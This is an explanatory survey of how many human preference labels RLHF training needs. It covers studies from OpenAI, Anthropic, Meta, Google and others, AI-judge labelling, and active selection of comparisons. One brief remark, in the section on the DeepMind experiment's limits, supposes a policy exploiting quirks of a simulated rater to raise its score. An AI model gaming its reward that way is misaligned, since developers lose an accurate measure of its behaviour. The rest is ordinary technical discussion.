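Copying kept the summaries accurate. OpenAI's researchers found no unsupported statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries by the model with 60,000 labels. For a model trained only on human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. But the researchers had wanted good summaries in the model's own words, and they thought the human-written reference summaries captured the overall message better. Raters preferred the copying model's summaries to the references on 96% of Reddit posts. OpenAI suspected that the raters were taking a shortcut, since checking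 whether a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is true.

The raters' choices also differed from the researchers' on individual questions. On Reddit summaries, a rater and a researcher picked the same one of four summaries 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 25% for random choices. OpenAI concluded that the limiting factor was the quality of its data, which the speed of online collection had made worse.

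Summarization is also a narrow task, but it is broader than the style tasks in that raters have to weigh accuracy, coverage and readability against one another. For a happy continuation, they only judge whether the text is happy. Summarization also involves much longer source texts and mistakes that are harder to spot. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it cannot show how much of any extra labelling was due to the additional standards.

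### From summaries to general assistants

OpenAI's next collection, for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept the task almost unchanged. It again used Reddit posts and gathered 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The 2019 collection had a similar number of labels, 60,000, but each was a choice among four outputs, so together they contained about 180,000 pairs.

OpenAI changed how it worked with raters, giving them detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and regularly telling them how they were doing. It also collected labels in large batches, which left more time for checking. Raters now agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. The models were also larger, at 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

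Raters preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after adjusting for length. OpenAI checked that the gain did not come simply from copying. The task and the number of labels had barely changed, so the improvement more likely came from better raters, better labels and larger models than from more labels. However, the labels took more work. Raters spent thousands of hours on the training set, and even 2,000 hours would be nearly two minutes per comparison.

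InstructGPT was the first of these systems designed for a wide range of requests. Ouyang and colleagues took most of the prompts from customers using earlier versions of the model. To keep the prompts varied, they removed near-duplicates and limited each user to 200.

InstructGPT's raters completed about half as many labelling tasks as the 2020 summarizer's raters and may have had fewer prompts to read, but their rankings contain at least three times as many pairs.

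InstructGPT had much less data for each kind of request. If the prompts that raters wrote had a similar mix to those from customers, only about 1,400 of the rankings involved summaries, and about 630 involved extracting information from a text. If every kind of request needed tens of thousands of comparisons, InstructGPT would have had far too few for most of its uses. Raters nevertheless strongly preferred it to GPT-3 across the mix of prompts, which suggests that different kinds of request shared many preferences. The overall win rate doesn't show whether its summaries were as good as those of a model trained only to summarize.

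Another experiment by Ouyang and colleagues shows why the variety of prompts matters. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Against a version of GPT-3 trained on OpenAI's own demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts, the FLAN model won 30% of the time and the T0 model 27%. The public collections concentrated on tasks that a program can grade easily, such as classification and question answering, but these tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. The experiment used demonstrations rather than comparisons, but it shows that a very large dataset can do worse than a small one that better matches what users ask for.

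Anthropic's early assistant had to be both helpful and harmless, and these goals often conflict. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how separate data was collected for each. For helpfulness, raters asked the model for help with any text-based task and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, raters tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply.

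They collected the comparisons in three stages:

- 44,000 on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmlessness, using an initial model
- 52,000 on helpfulness and 2,000 on harmlessness, using a model that usually generated 16 replies and kept the one an early reward model scored highest
- 22,000 on helpfulness, using RLHF models that Anthropic updated about once a week for five weeks

The total is about 162,000 comparisons. A typical conversation produced four of them, so they came from roughly 40,000 conversations.

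Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other standard. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would have scored about 50% on it, so the models trained mainly on helpfulness had learned to prefer the more harmful response. More helpfulness comparisons would not have fixed this. Models trained on both kinds of data learned both standards, and larger models were less sensitive to the ratio of the two.

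This is stronger evidence for the broad-task view than the growth in dataset sizes, because the failure followed directly from the missing standard. It shows that a second standard can require its own comparisons, but it doesn't establish that 44,000 are necessary.

Bai and colleagues also chose volume and variety over strict checking. They checked how well their raters wrote but did not filter them by how often they agreed with researchers, which was about 63% of the time. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work about as well as a smaller dataset with more checking. A developer who preferred strict checking might have collected far fewer comparisons for the same assistant.

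Their figure of 162,000 also leaves out some preference data. As *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes, Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' votes to indicate preference. Anthropic also dropped comparisons in which the rater had chosen the weakest level of preference.

Meta's collection for its Llama 2 chatbot was nearly nine times as large as Anthropic's. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons from Meta's own raters. Meta added about 1.5 million from public datasets, more than a million of them from Stack Exchange, for a total of 2,919,326. It trained two reward models on different mixes of this data. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and a sample of the rest, while the safety model trained mostly on safety data.

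Meta wanted as many different prompts as possible, so it had raters write their own and compare just two replies to each. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety so that a single model would not have to balance the two. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%.

Meta gathered comparisons in 14 weekly batches, a large part of them to keep its reward models accurate as the chatbot's replies changed. A developer who improves a narrow system over many rounds also needs fresh comparisons for this reason, so some of the 1.4 million comparisons reflect repeated training rather than the variety of requests.

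| Source | Task | What each label records | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | A simulated backflip | The better of two clips | 900 |
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Standard robot tasks | The better of two clips | 700 per task |
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Atari games | The better of two clips | 5,500 per game |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) | Text in a given style | The best of four outputs | 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 per style |
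| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) | Summaries | The best of four outputs | 15,000, 30,000 or 60,000 per type of text |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) | Summaries of Reddit posts | The better of two outputs | 64,832 |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Mixed customer requests | A ranking of four to nine outputs | 33,207 |
| Bai and colleagues (2022) | Helpful and harmless conversation | The better or more harmful of two outputs | About 162,000 |
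| *Llama 2* (2023) | Helpful and safe conversation | The better of two outputs | 1,418,091 from Meta's raters |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | General requests, science, code and 13 languages besides English | The better of two outputs, or a tie | 40,476 |

Even a single dataset can have different published sizes. Meta counted 176,625 comparisons in OpenAI's public summarization data, nearly three times the 64,832 that OpenAI reported. OpenAI had also released comparisons from its evaluations, which may explain some of the difference.

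### Dataset sizes since 2025

HelpSteer3-Preference, the most recent collection in the table, is also one of the smallest for a broad task. It is one of NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which Lambert identifies as the largest recent sets of human preferences released for models. It has about one thirty-fifth as many comparisons as Meta's raters made for Llama 2, so developers do not necessarily collect millions of labels for a broad task.

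However, the datasets companies release may be much smaller than those they collect for their own products, and the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models remains unknown. Lambert adds that many new teams use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of collecting any human preferences, so a human dataset may be small only because the team used other labels instead.

### Other reasons for the growth

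Budgets may also explain why projects with broader tasks collected more comparisons. The labels for an Atari game cost tens of dollars, while Lambert puts a smaller commercial contract for preference data at about $500,000, typically delivered over about six weeks. Developers may sign such a contract before they know how many comparisons will help, and its size can depend on the budget, the schedule and how many raters the vendor has available. Published counts can also understate the effort. In the 2019 experiments, OpenAI's vendor tested raters on extra questions and discarded the work of those who did badly. For a short training run, this screening could cost more than the labels themselves.

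The models grew as well, from GPT-2's 774 million parameters to 70 billion in the largest Llama 2. This should have reduced the data needed, since both OpenAI and Meta found that larger reward models were more accurate with the same number of comparisons. Datasets grew anyway, perhaps because broader tasks needed more data or because developers wanted better results.

Their goals became more ambitious. The 2019 style models had to beat an untuned GPT-2, the 2020 summarizer had to compete with human writers, and Meta wanted a chatbot that stayed helpful and safe over a conversation. As a model improves, its replies also tend to become harder to tell apart. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the raters' choice in 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons where they judged one reply significantly better, but in only 54.7% where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Progress late in training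 may therefore take more labels even when the range of requests stays the same.

The number of comparisons a developer used doesn't show how many it needed. OpenAI used 20,000 labels for its style tasks in one experiment, but 5,000 worked about as well. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons, and its reward models were still becoming more accurate when collection ended, so it had not reached the point where more data stopped helping.

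Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after finding that tens of thousands were enough for high-quality results. When its researchers examined 180 examples, the model's answers were often as good as those its annotators had written, so they moved more of their effort to comparisons. Meta gives no similarly informative stopping point for the comparisons.

A proper test of the broad-task view would keep the starting model, the raters and the target accuracy fixed while increasing the number of kinds of request. Researchers could then find the smallest dataset that reaches the target on every kind, and see how quickly its size grows. If going from 5 kinds to 20 took four times as many comparisons, that would mean comparisons for one kind help little with the others, whereas an increase of only a few hundred would mean a broader task needs little extra data. None of the collections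 in the table varied breadth in this way or tested whether serving a wider range of people requires more comparisons.

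## The view that AI judges can supply most of the labels

Even if a broader task needs many more comparisons, people may not have to make all of them. In ordinary RLHF, raters decide what counts as a good answer and apply that standard to thousands of pairs. Advocates of AI feedback want people to set the standard, by writing principles or labelling a small sample, and then have a language model apply it to as many outputs as the task requires. A developer who adds 20 new kinds of request then pays for computing time instead of raters' time. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

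The argument assumes the AI judge applies roughly the same standard people would. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI feedback as consistent but biased. More labels reduce noise but not bias. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, while an AI judge picks B 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model trained on many human labels would score A about 0.4 points above B, while one trained on many AI labels would score B about 2.2 points above A.

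### Written principles in place of harm labels

Anthropic's earlier assistant used about 44,000 human comparisons on harmlessness. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels of this kind with 16 written principles. One of them asks for the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The training works as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
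2. The model criticizes its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. It does this four times.
3. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each provocative prompt. A separate language model judges which is less harmful, again using a random principle.
5. Developers train a reward model on these judgements and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then run reinforcement learning as usual.

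The AI judge gives a probability for each answer instead of just naming a winner. If q is its probability for answer A, and P is the reward model's, the loss becomes:

loss = −q × log(P) − (1 − q) × log(1 − P)

This loss is lowest when P equals q, so the reward model learns that some decisions were close. Bai and colleagues got much better results with these probabilities than with all-or-nothing labels. But when the judge reasoned step by step, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and the trained model gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped.

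The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People still supplied 43% of the comparisons because AI feedback had replaced them only for harmlessness.

The resulting models almost never gave evasive replies, and raters judged them more harmless than models trained on human harm labels. But the test favored them, because Anthropic told the raters to prefer a reply that explained the model's objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The raters who had made the older harm labels had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion. The experiment therefore can't show that AI labels are more accurate than human labels made to the same standard.

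A developer can easily change the standard an AI judge applies. When Anthropic trained its model for too long, the model became harsh or told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Anthropic rewrote some of the judge's principles to discourage overreactions, which seemed to help, and a model could then relabel the data. With human labels, the same kind of change would have required people to label the data again.

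### AI and human labels compared

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels more directly. They had PaLM 2, a Google language model, label the same pairs that humans had compared in OpenAI's dataset of summaries and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies. They used each set of labels to train a separate reward model and policy, both much smaller than the judge.

On summaries, raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to its starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the one trained on human labels. On helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and raters who compared the two policies directly liked them about equally. On harmless conversation, raters considered 88% of replies harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human labels.

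This is good evidence that an AI label can replace a human label on these three tasks. But the comparison used equal numbers of AI and human labels, so it does not test the larger claim for AI feedback, that a developer can make up for weaker labels by generating many more of them.

The judge agreed with people only moderately, matching the human choice on about 78% of summaries, 69% of helpful replies and 72% of harmless ones. The researchers compared the summary figure with the 73% to 77% agreement between people, but they tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident, which made its task easier. The smallest PaLM 2 judge agreed with people on just 63% of these summaries. Even so, training on its labels produced a policy that beat the starting model 68% of the time. Adding AI labels to human labels did not improve on human labels alone.

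Later results are less consistent. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, researchers found that AI feedback made models more harmless but sometimes less correct, and suggested combining it with human feedback.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) tested five open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The models' labels matched the human labels 47% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. The largest model reached 90% on Nectar and 71% on UltraFeedback. But AI judges had produced the labels for both datasets, so these scores mainly show that AI judges agree with one another. The five models were smaller than the PaLM 2 model that did well in 2023, although size alone doesn't explain the result,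 because the largest model scored lowest on Anthropic's data.

### Human-checked labels as a guide for millions of pairs

A developer can show an AI judge how people labelled similar pairs, instead of having it label everything from written instructions. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this with 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources. Most of the comparisons already had labels of uncertain quality.

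| Part of the process | Number of pairs | Who checks the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 80,000 | People and language models |
| Stage 1, in eight rounds | Fewer than 1 million | People check fewer than 500,000, and language models label others |
| Stage 2 | The rest of the 40 million | Reward models and language models |
| Final training set | 26 million | No further checks |

In each round of Stage 1, the researchers trained a reward model and tested it on pairs that people had checked. For each pair it got wrong, they looked for up to eight similar pairs in the unchecked data. For each pair it got right, they looked for up to four if it had given the correct choice a probability of 0.6, and one if the probability was 0.9. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

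Stage 2 used no new human labels. The researchers kept a pair if its existing label matched the choice of a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs, and also matched the choice of either the best Stage 1 reward model or the language-model judges. In spot checks, people agreed with 86% of the labels the process kept and with 92% of its reversals.

Humans may have labelled far fewer than 500,000 pairs for this work. The team reports making 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months, or about 80,000 to 120,000 in total. The annotators could use search engines and leading language models as long as they made the final judgement themselves, so even the human labels relied partly on AI.

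A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the 26 million pairs, averaged 85.8 across seven tests. The best earlier open model had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. Experiments with earlier versions of the data help to explain the gain:

- Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the seed data brought almost no improvement.
- In the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points. Filtering them by hand raised it by 2.3.
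- Adding similar human-labelled examples to the judges' prompts gave 0.9 points more than using the judges without examples.
- After eight rounds, the process with human guidance reached 79.0, or 83.0 when it also reversed labels that looked wrong. Without human guidance, it reached about 74 either way.
- About 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the best earlier model.

Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of nearly 40 public datasets. The best of these models averaged 69.4, and a model trained on all the datasets together averaged 68.9. Pooling therefore added many labels without producing a better reward model. The datasets have different standards and errors, which pooling does not reconcile.

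This is the strongest evidence for combining a modest number of human labels with many AI labels, and it is also evidence against using no human labels. One weakness is that models or programs produced the labels for most of the seven tests, so the scores partly measure agreement with other automatic judgements. On a separate internal test with human labels, the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with people 81% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o.

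### Spreading 500 labels with a probe

Galatolo and Beloucif started with far fewer human labels. When a language model reads an answer, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text internally. The researchers found that activations for preferred and rejected answers differed on average, even in models with no preference training. They used this difference to label new pairs:

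1. Collect up to 500 human comparisons.
2. Run both answers in each pair through the model and record the activations from its middle layers.
3. Train a linear probe, a very small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict which answers people preferred.
4. Use the probe to label up to 50,000 other pairs.
5. Train the policy on those labels with a method such as DPO.

On Anthropic's data, the probe agreed with the human labels 57% to 62% of the time, nearly as often as people agree with one another on this dataset (about 63%).

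The researchers then compared DPO on the probe's labels with DPO on human labels alone. When both methods used 500 human labels, the probe's labels gave better results for four of five models. According to Galatolo and Beloucif, DPO on human labels alone catches up somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, though for Gemma 3 4B it was already ahead at 1,000. On this dataset, the probe therefore reduced the number of human labels needed by a factor of roughly two to five.

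They also claim that the method can compete with training on up to 100 times as many human labels, but this is much less well supported than the smaller saving. With DPO, all five models did better with the full 50,000 human labels. The probe looked stronger with IPO, a related training method, but IPO gave strange results. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, every model trained with IPO on random labels beat its counterpart trained on the probe's labels.

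### Sending hard cases to people

A developer could also let an AI judge label the easy pairs and send only the hard ones to people. Suppose the judge labels 100,000 pairs. It gets 95% right of the 80,000 it is confident about, but only 60% of the other 20,000, so its overall accuracy is 88%. If people label those 20,000 instead, with 84% accuracy, overall accuracy rises to about 93%, and people label only one-fifth of the pairs.

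The saving depends on whether the judge is less confident when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues found that their judge's probabilities were fairly reliable when it answered directly, but not when it reasoned first, because it then became almost certain of every choice. Lee and colleagues had their judge compare every pair twice, once in each order, because smaller models in particular tended to favor an answer for its position. Pairs on which the verdict changes are good candidates for human labeling. Both checks can miss a consistent bias, however. A judge that always favors long answers may give the same verdict in both orders, with high confidence.

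Liu and colleagues sent pairs from areas where the reward model was weak to language models, while their annotators prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs. This is nearly the opposite of sending hard cases to people. If an annotator could not tell which answer was better, the team discarded the pair. They also found language models faster and more reliable than their annotators on mathematics and programming. A pair can be hard to judge because it requires expertise or because people's tastes differ. When it requires expertise, a person who lacks it may do worse than an AI judge with a search engine.

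Sending only the hard cases to people also leaves nobody checking the easy ones. Having people label a small random sample as well would reveal cases where the AI judge was confident but wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent theoretical work on combining plentiful, biased AI labels with a limited number of good human labels, including conditions under which the combination recovers human preferences.

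### Rubrics and automatic checks

Some methods need no comparisons because the judge scores each output separately. Lee and colleagues had a small PaLM 2 judge rate outputs from 1 to 10 during training, then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. On summaries, raters preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time over one trained on the same judge's comparisons. Scoring each new output directly also avoids relying on a reward model trained only on an older policy's outputs.

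As Lambert describes, developers have more recently extended this approach with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A simple rubric score is:

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

A rubric for emails about refunds might give 3 points for stating the correct amount, 2 for giving the payment date and 1 for apologizing. A person can write that rubric once, and an AI judge can use it to score thousands of emails. But it doesn't help with poems, so a broad task still needs many rubrics, or general ones that leave more to the judge.

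Singh (2026) argues in *Scaling Up AI Alignment* that rubrics could make human feedback easier to scale, though it is difficult to get good ones from people. She also says that researchers need to do more to test whether AI judges reproduce human preferences. LMUnit is a pair of models that judge answers against rubrics. The better one scored 82.1 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The best earlier conventional reward model that Liu and colleagues included, which was trained on poorly checked comparisons of answers, scored lower, at 76.7. Their own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on well-checked comparisons, scored higher, at 84.1.

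When a program can check an answer, a developer may need neither a rubric nor an AI judge. Some kinds of request then need no preference comparisons, or at least none for correctness. Coding and mathematics made up about 40% of the pairs in the Skywork data, so this could greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed, although many coding questions have no test to run.

In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) went further and used no labels, rubrics or tests. They rewarded a policy for writing text to which a second language model assigned high probability. The method improved several small models. They say it matched DPO on a one-billion-parameter model, but it won only 44% of comparisons against the DPO version, with ties counted as half a win. Replacing the second model with one that had random weights still produced a small improvement,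 so part of the gain did not come from what the second model had learned.

### Objections to AI judges

Critics say that AI judges inherit the preferences of the people whose feedback shaped them. Galatolo and Beloucif found some evidence of this using PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. Models' activations for preferred and rejected answers differed clearly before fine-tuning, but the difference was much smaller or absent afterward. They conclude that fine-tuned models may be poor judges for people outside the mainstream, although the difference in activations doesn't directly measure how often a judge is wrong.

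One reply is to collect a small set of labels from the people in question. When the researchers used 500 such labels on PRISM, the probe matched or beat training on all the human labels in most of their tests. They measured this by how closely the model's answers resembled the preferred ones, and did not ask those people to judge the answers.

AI judges may also reward length, polish or text that resembles their own. A judge that scores text by the probability it assigns to it favors text like its own almost by definition, and Gorbett and Shirazi list drift toward the judging model's style as a risk. Human raters have similar weaknesses. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, both AI and human labels led to longer outputs, and both resulting models still beat the starting model after an adjustment for length.

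Careful checking can reduce the effect of style. On RM-Bench, the best earlier model in the Skywork comparison fell from 80% accuracy to 54% when the worse answer had the more attractive style. The new 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 95% to 87%. Its developers used several language models as judges because each had its own biases. Using several judges helps with biases that differ between models, but any bias they share will remain.

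AI judges may be less reliable on kinds of requests that people haven't labelled. Without human guidance, the Skywork judges agreed with human-checked labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With similar human-labelled examples and the rest of the process, agreement rose to 93% and 84%. A new kind of request may have no similar examples. More than 95% of the Skywork pairs are in English, so a judge of Polish poetry would have few relevant examples to use. Advocates can answer that a few hundred new labels might fill such a gap, but someone would have to notice the gap before collecting them.

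### Human labels missing from the count

| Source | AI labels | Human labels reported for training | Other human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness | 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness | 16 principles, 42,496 prompts written to provoke harm, and more than 18,000 comparisons to test the models |
| Lee and colleagues | One for each pair in three datasets | None for the policies trained on AI labels | 3,000 to 4,000 labelled pairs per task, used to choose the judge's instructions |
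| Liu and colleagues | Most of 26 million pairs | Fewer than 500,000 pairs | Human labels already present in the public datasets |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | Up to 50,000 pairs | 500 pairs | Conversations that people had with a model to create the original dataset |

The AI judge may also have been trained on human feedback, since companies usually fine-tune their language models before anyone uses them to label data. Lee and colleagues avoided part of this problem by choosing PaLM 2 models that had been trained on demonstrations but not with reinforcement learning. The Skywork judges included commercial assistants such as GPT-4o and Claude, and outsiders cannot count the human labels used to train them.

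AI feedback does not always reduce the absolute number of human labels either. Liu and colleagues suggest that on the order of 100,000 carefully chosen human labels are enough to guide a process like theirs. That is a small fraction of the 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2, but about three times the number of prompts for which InstructGPT's raters ranked responses.

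## The view that choosing comparisons well cuts the number needed

AI judges make each label cheaper, while researchers who work on active exploration try to reduce the number of labels needed. They think most comparisons in an ordinary dataset teach a reward model very little, often because the rater's choice is predictable. If the reward model correctly gives one output a 98% chance of winning, the rater's choice supplies at most about 0.14 bits of information on average, compared with up to one bit when the model cannot predict the choice. Other comparisons go out of date because training changes the policy until it no longer writes outputs like those the raters judged.

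Active selection addresses the first problem by picking, from many possible pairs, the one whose label should be most informative. Online collection addresses the second by labelling the current policy's outputs. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier studies of active selection reported that it cut the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five. Their own method, developed at Google DeepMind, matched ordinary offline training with less than a tenth of the labels.

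### Why online collection needs fewer labels

Suppose the starting model points out a mistake in the user's question in one answer out of 100, and training raises this to one in two. With offline collection, where both answers come from the starting model, both point out the mistake in only one comparison out of 10,000. A dataset of 200,000 comparisons then has about 20 from which the reward model could learn to tell a graceful correction from a clumsy one. When the answers come from the improved policy, one pair in four has two corrections, so a batch of 64 comparisons contains about 16 such pairs.

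Online labels cover the outputs the reward model will score next. OpenAI's 2019 summarization models did better with online labels, but its style models did not.

A simple way to collect labels online is to pause periodically, label the latest policy's outputs and retrain. Shorter intervals work better, but each round requires training a new reward model and a new policy on all the data so far. A fully online method adjusts both models slightly after every small batch. Earlier methods of this kind tended to improve for a while and then collapse.

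### Finding what the reward model has yet to learn

A reward model's prediction for a pair can be close to 50% because the model has not yet learned what people prefer (epistemic uncertainty) or because people are evenly split (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels help a great deal in the first case and very little in the second. An obvious rule for active selection is to label the pairs with predictions closest to 50%, but this rule does not distinguish between the two cases.

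An ensemble, which is a group of reward models that differ slightly from one another, can help to separate the two. Here is an example with four members:

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first output wins | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88, 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.00005 |
| C | 0.10, 0.20, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For pair C, the distances are 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the variance is (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 4 = 0.125. Pairs B and C have the same average, but the members agree that B is a toss-up and disagree sharply about C. The highest-variance rule picks C because a label for it will show that some of the members are probably wrong.

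### The Google DeepMind experiment

Asghari and colleagues used this rule to train a version of Gemma, a Google language model, with 9 billion parameters. It had already learned from demonstrations but had not been through RLHF. They took 200,000 training prompts from an internal collection that covers writing, coding, summarization, mathematics, science and other subjects, and set aside 1,000 more for the final evaluation. They compared four methods:

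- Offline RLHF collected all its labels on the starting model's outputs, then trained the reward model and the policy.
- Periodic RLHF collected new labels from the latest policy and retrained after every 25,600 labels.
- Online RLHF updated both models after every 64 labels, using randomly chosen pairs of outputs.
- Information-directed exploration did the same, but chose the pairs with an ensemble.

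The exploration method works as follows:

1. For each of 64 prompts, the policy writes 16 outputs, which make 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 members predicts the winner of each pair.
3. The method sends the pair with the highest variance to be labelled.
4. The 64 new labels update the reward model and the ensemble.
5. The reward model's predictions then update the policy, on these 64 prompts and on another 64 that need no labels.

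Training 100 separate reward models of this size would take a lot of computation, so the ensemble's members share the main body of one reward model and each adds two small networks. One of the two keeps its random starting weights, which helps the members stay different where there are few labels. These additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

To prevent a collapse, the researchers changed the signal that tells the policy how strongly to favor an output:

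signal for A = P(A preferred to B) − 1/2 + ε

Without ε, an output with a 70% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.20 and its rival gets −0.20. If ε is 0.01, the signals become +0.21 and −0.19. The researchers call ε, a small positive term, an affirmative nudge. Training more slowly or returning to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the worst of the collapse, but gave poorer results.

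One prompt was to classify a remark about getting water from food as positive or negative. Before any labels were collected, the lowest-variance pair among 16 outputs was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral", so a rater's choice between them would show which of two different answers the rater preferred.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the exploration method matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The choice of pairs explains only part of this tenfold saving, which also comes from frequent updates and the nudge. Asghari and colleagues say that online learning and exploration each brought large gains.

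### Limits of the result

The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model. The researchers wanted a simulator more complex than the policy so that the results would be more likely to carry over to people. But the simulator drew its choices from the Bradley-Terry model, the same rule the reward models in training assume. Human raters have different standards, get tired and may not follow that rule.

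The simulator also determined the final win rates, so exploiting one of its quirks would have counted as an improvement in the policy. A human evaluation, or even a different reward model as judge, would have been a stronger test.

Real raters would also slow the method down. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 310 rounds, and each round must wait for the raters to finish the previous one. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* that such frequent updates are impractical for large projects, which need many raters working in parallel. The method also requires 16 outputs per label instead of two, so it saves labelling but uses more computing.

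Asghari and colleagues project a much larger gain with more data. They expect a million labels to do as much with their method as a billion would with offline RLHF, which is a 1,000-fold saving. This projection comes from fitting a curve to each method's results:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n labels, and a and b are constants fitted to each method. The number of offline labels needed to match n exploration labels grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂), where b₁ is the value of b for exploration and b₂ is the value for offline RLHF. The published gains of tenfold at 20,000 labels and 1,000-fold at a million imply that b₁/b₂ is about 2.2. If the ratio were 1.8 and the gain at 20,000 labels were still tenfold, the gain at a million would be about 230-fold.

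The projection is therefore sensitive to small errors in the fit, and it extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the data used in the experiment. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. The measured tenfold gain is much better supported than the projected one.

Others cannot easily check either figure. The researchers developed all four methods by trial and error, and they say they did not intend to give enough detail to reproduce the results. The prompts are also internal to Google.

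### Whether near-ties are the best pairs to label

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that variance alone can point to the wrong pairs. Their goal is a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair. If it estimates a score difference of 3, give or take 2, the first output is already the clear winner. If it estimates 0.2, give or take 0.5, either output could be better, even though the margin of error is smaller. Their simpler method labels the pair with the highest value of:

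remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated score difference|

The values here are −1 and 0.3, so it picks the second pair.

They also prove that this can save many labels in an artificial case with d unrelated pairs. The score difference is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε. A method that uses only the margin of error spreads its labels almost evenly and needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε². The new rule stops labelling the easy pairs early, so it needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions come to 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithms.

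Near-ties are the pairs with the most left to learn, but people are also least consistent when judging them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 0.1 means that raters choose the better output only 52.5% of the time. Establishing the winner with 95% confidence would take roughly 1,500 independent judgements, compared with about 15 if the difference were 1.

Near-ties are still worth labelling if what the reward model learns from one close pair applies to many others. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label gives about the score difference is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first output wins. This is 0.25 for an exact tie, about 0.20 for a difference of 1 and only about 0.02 for a difference of 4.

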